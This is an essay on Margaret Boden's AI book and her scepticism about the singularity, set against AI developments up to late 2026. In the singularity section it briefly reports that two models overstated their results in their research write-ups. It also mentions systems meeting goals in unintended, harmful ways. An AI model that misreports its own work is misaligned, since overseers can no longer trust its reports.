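Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good gave the core of the argument in 1965. He called the first "ultraintelligent machine" the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He later became much gloomier. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" in 1993 and argued that governments could not prevent such an event even if they all wanted to. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the most optimistic of the three. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected human-level AI by about 2030 and the singularity in 2045, ending disease and even unwanted death.

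### Boden's replies

Boden argues almost entirely against step 1. In *Human-level AI*, a lecture at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Boden (2015) named three obstacles to general intelligence: relevance, computer vision, and the lack of a "semantic web", a version of the web that labels its contents so that programs can use their meaning. She wrote in the abstract that "No AGI means no Singularity," so if these obstacles kept AGI out of reach, the later steps of the argument could not follow.

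Kurzweil expected exponential growth in computing power to overcome such obstacles. Boden agreed that power would increase greatly but thought the field needed "powerful ideas, not just powerful hardware". In the Oxford University Press interview she went further, saying truly human-level AI would require a complete theory of human psychology. That would be true if engineers had to design every ability themselves, but the Sussex group had evolved a working robot without knowing beforehand how it would see.

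Another proposed way around the obstacles is whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and reproducing it in software, so that nobody needs a theory of how it thinks. Boden objects that a map of the brain's connections doesn't explain what they do. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in the human brain. Biologists published a map of the worm's neural connections in 1986, but 30 years later they still couldn't derive its behaviour from the map.

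Boden's reply is a good reason not to expect a brain emulation soon, though it doesn't rule one out and she doesn't say that it does. A supporter of emulation could answer that one can copy a book without being able to read it. But a copyist has to know which marks are letters and which are stains, and nobody knows how much of a brain's chemistry an emulation would have to include.

Boden's position was more qualified than her strongest phrases suggest. She told the Oxford University Press interviewer that AI could equal human intelligence in principle, because there is nothing magical about the brain, but that in practice it "probably won't", because the project is too difficult and too expensive. In the same interview she called the singularity "nonsense", but her reason was that AI was nowhere near general intelligence. She also granted that an AI that equalled human intelligence could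 probably surpass it. She thereby conceded much of steps 2 and 3, so her case depends almost entirely on how hard step 1 is. Both the difficulty and the expense can change.

### The dangers she thought nearer

Boden was sceptical about the singularity but still worried about AI. The abstract of her Cambridge lecture lists unemployment, computer companions and autonomous robots, some of them military, as dangers that do not depend on superintelligence. She saw some good in the fuss about an "illusory" singularity because it had alerted the AI community to these dangers. She had taken part in that community's discussions, on a 2008–09 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and at a conference on AI's future in Puerto Rico in 2015.

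Boden did not deny that AI would create new jobs. Bealing (2018), in *It is "sheer fantasy" to think AI will ever match an intelligent human*, an interview for the University of Sussex, reports her view that these would be fewer than the jobs it displaced and would go to well-educated people. She gave no figures. In her British Academy interview later that year, she said that computers could already do much of the searching for precedents that young lawyers do. She also doubted that a universal basic income would solve the problem, because it was unclear who would pay for it if a few companies held most of the wealth and avoided tax, and because people with enough money might still not find a satisfying way to live without work.

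Boden objected to AI companions on moral grounds. She had no objection to a robot that plays music for a lonely person, but she told Bealing that one meant to have emotionally sensible conversations would be "a terrible betrayal of someone's human dignity". In her 2018 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, she supported this view by quoting Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and in 1976 called it "simply obscene" to substitute a computer for a person in tasks that involve respect, understanding and love. Velcro City's *Cold equations in the care vacuum* reproduces the passage.

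The obvious reply is that many frail people would otherwise have nobody. Boden thought that was terrible too, but no worse than leaving them with a machine. Part of her worry was presumably deception. In 2010 she had helped to draft principles for British roboticists, one of which says that a robot should not exploit vulnerable users by hiding that it is a machine. But deception can't be her only worry, since someone might know that the companion is a machine and still be glad of the conversation. The rest of her objection is about what people owe one another, which the user's satisfaction doesn't settle.

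### What the reviewers thought

Reviewers mostly admired Boden's knowledge and disagreed about whether a beginner could follow her. Robert Colvile reviewed the book alongside two other books in The Spectator's *Dancing with robots* (2016). He wrote that Boden "really knows her stuff" and that she defined cybernetics more clearly in a paragraph than Thomas Rid had in the 400 pages of *Rise of the Machines*. But once she became technical, he found she offered general readers "perilously little purchase", and he complained about the number of brackets. He recommended Luke Dormehl's *Thinking Machines* instead.

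The publisher's blurbs include Colvile's praise but omit his complaint. They also quote Barbara Kiser, who called the book "a masterclass of a book" in *Nature*, and Mark Greener of *Fortean Times*, who thought it accessible "even for the complete AI novice". PJ Moar agreed with Colvile in a 2018 blog review, welcoming Boden's grounded view of AI's prospects but saying that he thought her style often got in the way. Moar suggested Nils Nilsson's longer history as a more satisfying alternative.

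*An artificial threat?* (Physics World, 2016) called the last chapter "insightful" and summarized its conclusion as saying that the singularity is possible in theory but "effectively never going to happen in practice". That wording is firmer than Boden's own "probably won't".

The book's most enthusiastic detailed review, *AI, its nature and future*, appeared in the journal *Information Research*. The reviewer warned that the arguments were dense and "not an easy read", but wanted the book on the reading list of every course in information science, cognitive science and computer science. The reviewer also added an argument against inferring superintelligence from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The reviewer compared this to inferring that the continents will grow because the population does, and argued that researchers would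 have to solve all of AI's remaining problems, including how human memory works and what every neuron in the brain does, before anyone could use the extra computing power.

The reviewer is right that the inference has a gap, since extra computing power does little for some programs, such as a planner that tries every sequence of actions. Anyone who argues from Moore's law therefore also needs a premise about how much ability the extra power brings. In a lecture, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) argues that recognising patterns depends on storing and retrieving information well, so it is hard to connect speed as such with greater intelligence.

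The comparison with continents is poor, however, because computing power helps a learning system to learn, whereas a growing population does not create land. Boden told Bealing that researchers had only recently had enough computing power to exploit ideas from the 1980s. They had not first needed to find out what every neuron does. Kurzweil also does not rely on Moore's law alone, since he expects studies of the brain to supply the software. Boden's reply about brain emulation addresses his argument more directly than the reviewer's does.

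None of these reviewers set out to refute her scepticism, although Colvile ended by wondering whether machines might take the lead "surprisingly soon". Her audience in Cambridge in 2015 had challenged her more. According to Chace's *Professor Margaret Boden's talk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risks*, she said that computer vision systems could recognise an animal's face only from the front, and several listeners objected that Google's and Facebook's systems could now do so from any angle.

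They argued longer about relevance. In her lecture, Boden described a young man who could pick 30 pounds of blackberries in a day and a young woman who could pick 20. An AI would say that together they would pick 50, while adults would smile and suggest a smaller number. Some listeners weren't convinced that a machine could never understand such a hint. The example shows what a program that only adds would miss, but not why a program that knew more about young people would have to miss it too.

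### Her statements of 2018

By 2018 Boden was stating some of her views more strongly. She told Bealing in January that she wouldn't be surprised if no AI ever became more intelligent than a human across the board. But she dismissed as "sheer fantasy" the idea that a machine could ever converse "in a rich and subtle way" with an educated person about matters of human interest. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because a machine that surpassed people across the board could hold such a conversation. Anyone certain that no machine will ever hold one should be at least as certain that no machine will surpass people across the board.

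Boden explained why she doubted machine conversation in the British Academy interview, published that November. She said the programs of the time "don't understand language at all" and that they used ready-made phrases or picked words that tended to occur together in human writing. Her example was a goal David Beckham scored from inside his own half in 1996. A program could report that he had scored from a long way out, but she knew of none that could identify why the goal was special and find the words to describe it.

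In the same interview, she said robots would not take over because they wouldn't be intelligent enough and wouldn't want to. The second reason is the subject of her *Aeon* essay *Robot says: Whatever* (Boden, 2018), which she adapted from a lecture in Cambridge that June. She begins with John Marcher, the hero of Henry James's story *The Beast in the Jungle*, who discovers too late that nobody has ever really mattered to him. Boden writes that this sets him apart from other people but not from AI systems, for which nothing matters. The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes the essay's central claim, that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling".

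This may well be right about the computers of 2018, but as a claim about all computers it goes beyond chapter 6, where she had said that nobody knows whether a machine could have experiences. *Meh bots* (2018), a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, objected that she hadn't shown why computers could never have motives.

The same post questions whether an AI needs motives to be dangerous. Learning systems often meet their goals in ways that nobody intended. A self-driving car, for example, might avoid collisions by forcing other cars off the road, without caring about anything. Boden conceded something close to this in the British Academy interview. She said that robots would not want things of their own, but that in solving the problems people set them they "might come up with solutions which don't suit us".

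## The book's judgements compared with AI in 2026

The large language models (LLMs) behind today's conversational systems grew out of two techniques that Boden mentions in passing, word vectors and next-word prediction. The word vectors of 2015 gave each word one fixed list of numbers, so "bank" had the same list in a passage about rivers as in one about loans. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a network that recalculates every word's list in each of many layers, using the other words in the passage. Engineers train it on enormous amounts of text by having it predict each next word and using backpropagation to reduce the error. Predicting well takes more than grammar, since to complete "Jill invited Jack to her party, so he bought her a", a network needs something like the default assumption that guests bring presents, which Boden thought classical frames handled better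 than word vectors. Developers then train the network further, on people's ratings of its answers and on problems with checkable solutions, so that it learns to converse, reason in written steps and use software.

### Conversation

In 2018 Boden called it "sheer fantasy" that a machine could converse richly and subtly with an educated person. Jones and Bergen ran the best-known experiment since then, a Turing test with 284 people, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). In each game a judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who uses slang, judges chose it as the human 73% of the time. Without that persona they chose it 36% of the time, so they were right 64% of the time, which is below Turing's 70%. They chose ELIZA,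 a chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal version, adds 15-minute games, in which judges chose the newer GPT-5 over the person 59% of the time.

Two other experiments removed the time limit and got opposite results. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), judges identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish and predicted that it would fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English. After games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. A sample of 36 is too small to rule out a slight ability to spot the machine, but it does rule out accuracy near the 97% in the other experiment. The most likely explanation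 for the difference is that ChatGPT 5.2 is about two years newer than GPT-4-Turbo.

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. In the Finnish experiment, the model wrote its own instructions for playing a person, which suggests that this weakness is fading.

Passing for a human stranger is easier than what Boden had in mind. Judges in the American games mostly made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Her forecast has still failed, because current models can discuss a novel or a family quarrel at length and respond to what the other person has said. Boden also claimed that programs "don't understand language at all". Searle made the same kind of claim with his Chinese room argument, and a Turing test can't settle it.

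### Common sense and relevance

Boden thought AI lacked a human sense of what matters in a situation. Early in 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four AI systems whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), people discussing the post on the forum Hacker News connected the mistake with the frame problem.

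Wu, Xue and colleagues wrote 1,145 questions of this kind for *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026). In each, they hid an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among distracting numbers. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and rejected the plan 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. The team kept rewriting questions until a strong model failed them, so these figures don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

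Wu and colleagues' finding about the cause is more useful. When they removed the misleading task and asked about the underlying fact, the models often answered correctly. Some of the models' first answers even mentioned the problem but continued with the plan anyway. NELL had no belief about pushing string, whereas these models usually have the relevant fact but fail to apply it, which is closer to what Boden meant by the frame problem.

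On other tests, models are quickly catching up with people. In March 2026, *BrainBench* gave eight models 100 questions that are trivial for people, and the Claude models got 74 to 80% right. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions about everyday situations, nine people averaged 83.7%, and Tabbit reports 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. Poor test design may also explain some of the earlier failures. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) argues that one unfavourable comparison overestimated people and underestimated the models.

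Reliability remains a problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 very easy tasks in groups of four close variants, starting from tasks that at least one recent model had got wrong. The top five models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to get every repeat and every variant right, their average score fell to 85.8%.

The nearest thing to Boden's blackberry-pickers is ShellBench, a test of AI agents that the OpenClaw Foundation released in November 2026 with researchers from Berkeley and several companies. According to yam News (2026), a Taiwanese news site, an agent receives a short request and access to a simulated person's files. There are typically 188 files, including emails, receipts, out-of-date notes and some attempted fraud, and nobody tells the agent which ones matter or which are private. The best of 12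 models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5% of its attempts. According to a second yam News report, agents failed to arrange for a child to be picked up from school in 79.5% of attempts, and recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 40.3% of attempts at a billing task.

Boden's description of the difficulty has therefore held up better than her forecast. Machines have learned from text most of the common knowledge that CYC's programmers tried to type in, and a good deal of skill in applying it. She was wrong that no method known in 2015 could achieve this. But when the relevant facts are scattered among many irrelevant ones, the best systems still make mistakes that a competent adult would seldom make.

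### Exact reasoning

Boden thought neural networks were unsuited to logic and arithmetic. In autumn 2026, such networks proved theorems that mathematicians had been attempting for decades. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that on November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s.

The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a grid with 20 rows, each is a sum of about 2.4 quintillion products, and the two sums differ only in plus and minus signs. The signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in only a few thousand steps. The new theorem rules out a comparable shortcut for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications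 it requires is not bounded by any fixed power of the number of rows.

Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Kelly and colleagues mention other computer-checked work from 2026, including a Lean proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

A checker also stops errors from accumulating. If it rejects each wrong step and the network tries again, 100 steps that are each right 99% of the time take about 101 attempts on average, and the finished chain has no mistakes. A network that got only half its steps right would need about 200 attempts. The network still has to find the right steps, and nobody had found them for VP ≠ VNP in more than 40 years. Boden's judgement of deep learning was wrong about exact reasoning.

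### Deep learning and hybrids

Lean is symbolic AI of the kind Boden expected to remain necessary, so a network working with Lean is a hybrid system. But she expected the symbolic part to do the step-by-step thinking, which networks did badly. In these proofs the network does it and Lean checks it. Using Lean doesn't show that a network can't reason without it, just as it doesn't show this about human mathematicians who use Lean.

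Some results favour combining LLMs more closely with symbolic methods. *ProRAC* (2025) pairs an LLM with a symbolic method for working out the effects of successive actions. It performed well on three sets of problems, and its remaining mistakes matched old difficulties in symbolic AI, such as keeping track of what an action leaves unchanged. In ShellBench, changing only the software that connects a model to its files and tools moved the model's score by up to about ten percentage points, although the choice of model mattered more.

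Boden was right that the strongest systems would combine networks with symbolic programs, but wrong about where most of their ability would come from. Most of it comes from deep learning, which she said "isn't the answer". Networks can also learn most of the step-by-step reasoning that she expected to need a separate symbolic system.

### Creativity

AI researchers now put Boden's three types of creativity to practical use. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns each type into a method for an LLM to search for solutions. In transformational search, for example, the model changes the rules about what counts as a solution.

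*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) uses the same types to grade agents' attempts at machine-learning tasks. An exact repeat of an earlier attempt counts as routine. An attempt is combinational if every element it adds to the previous attempt had appeared in some earlier one. This grading measures novelty against the agent's own past attempts, so an idea can count as new even if engineers have used it for years. Boden drew the relevant distinction in *The Creative Mind*, where she separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before.

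In 2026, AI produced new mathematical ideas. Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes a proof by OpenAI's AI of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a program can approximate the best answer to a hard problem. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. It is harder to say whether this is transformational. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives non-Euclidean geometry as an example of transformation, because it changed the rules of geometry. A new construction that keeps the ordinary rules of proof looks more like exploration, though of a very high order.

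*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) calls Boden's framework outgrown and criticises academics for using it to dismiss AI's work as sophisticated search. The criticism of the academics is fair, but it doesn't count against Boden's types of creativity, which anyone can apply to a proof without deciding beforehand what a machine can do. Boden's point about outside standards also still holds, because Lean can certify that a proof is valid, but people had long since decided that these problems were worth solving.

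### Vision and robots

Boden said that AI could not reliably reason with diagrams or fold clothes. Models have since become good at diagrams. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about diagrams, charts and other images, people averaged 60.3%, and *Thinking with images* (OpenAI, April 2025) reported 86.8% for the company's o3 model. But models still make the most elementary mistakes in vision. Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded, on tasks such as counting the coffee mugs without steam. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

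Robots can now fold clothes too. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described a robot model, π*0.6, that folded laundry in real homes. On some of its hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the amount of work it completed and roughly halved its failures. This is real progress on a task Boden chose for its difficulty, though such robots are far from doing the housework. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, with self-driving cars the notable exception. Boden's judgement about diagrams is out of date, and her judgement about clothes is becoming so. Her broader view that AI has difficulty with bodies and surroundings has held up better than anything she said about language.

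### AI companions

Boden objected to AI companions on moral grounds, but her worry about harm can be tested. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the kinds of conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to the chatbot more.

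The evidence so far suggests that brief use can comfort people and that heavy use is at least a warning sign. It doesn't answer Boden's objection about dignity, because someone can feel better and still be owed other people's company. Her concern about deception has become more pressing, because Jones and Bergen found that people who knew about LLMs or frequently used chatbots were no better at spotting one.

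### The singularity

Boden's case against the singularity depended on AGI not being in sight, which researchers who lead the field now dispute. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI within two to three years, according to *It's Soon* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, as Digg reported in November 2026. Neither is a neutral observer, but their dates are close to, or earlier than, Kurzweil's of about 2030.

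The next step in the argument, that AI will improve AI, has partly begun. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also covers all kinds of work, whereas the argument depends on AI coming up with important new ideas.

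Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested that ability more directly. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a company can hand over a great deal of research to AI systems before they can replace the people with the best ideas.

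Boden's "isn't within sight" judgement no longer holds. Her scepticism about the singularity is still defensible, but it now needs a different argument, about whether automated research would speed up without limit. She gave little attention to that question because she thought it would not arise.

### Consciousness

Boden left it open whether a computer could feel anything, and philosophers and scientists still disagree. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at Sussex whom Boden thanks in the book, thinks it unlikely. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely to depend on life than on computation. This resembles the argument about metabolism in Boden's chapter 6, except that Seth accepts the link between life and mind that she regarded as unproven. He also reports that David Chalmers thinks conscious machines may be possible before long and that Geoffrey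 Hinton thinks they already exist.

Functionalists, who hold that a mind depends on what its parts do, not what they are made of, can reply with a thought experiment Chalmers published in the 1990s. In it, surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person still behaves the same way and reports the same experiences. If consciousness needs living cells, it must fade or vanish during the replacement without the person noticing, which Chalmers finds hard to believe.

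A defender of Seth's view can answer that neurons keep themselves alive as well as passing signals, so a chip that copied everything they do might also have to be alive. The success of LLMs has made the question more urgent but hasn't settled it, because a model that has learned from people's descriptions of their feelings will describe feelings whether or not it has any.

### The obituaries and her foresight

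Boden died in Brighton on July 18, 2025, aged 88. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, wrote her obituary for *Nature*, and in the title she gives it on her own website, she credits Boden with having "defined the area of computational creativity" (Bryson (2025), in *Margaret Boden Obituary*). The studies that build Boden's three types of creativity into tests and search methods support this. The New York Times obituary, which *Margaret Boden 1936~2025* (2025) largely reproduces, credited her with "prescient insights" into AI's possibilities and limitations.

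Some of Boden's views were prescient. She saw that relevance would be harder for machines than knowledge, and she worried about AI companions well before millions of people had one. She was also right to concede that machines without desires could still cause trouble. An agent that recommends paying the same bill twice is a minor example. But she greatly underestimated how well AI would handle conversation and exact reasoning, and how much deep learning would be able to do.
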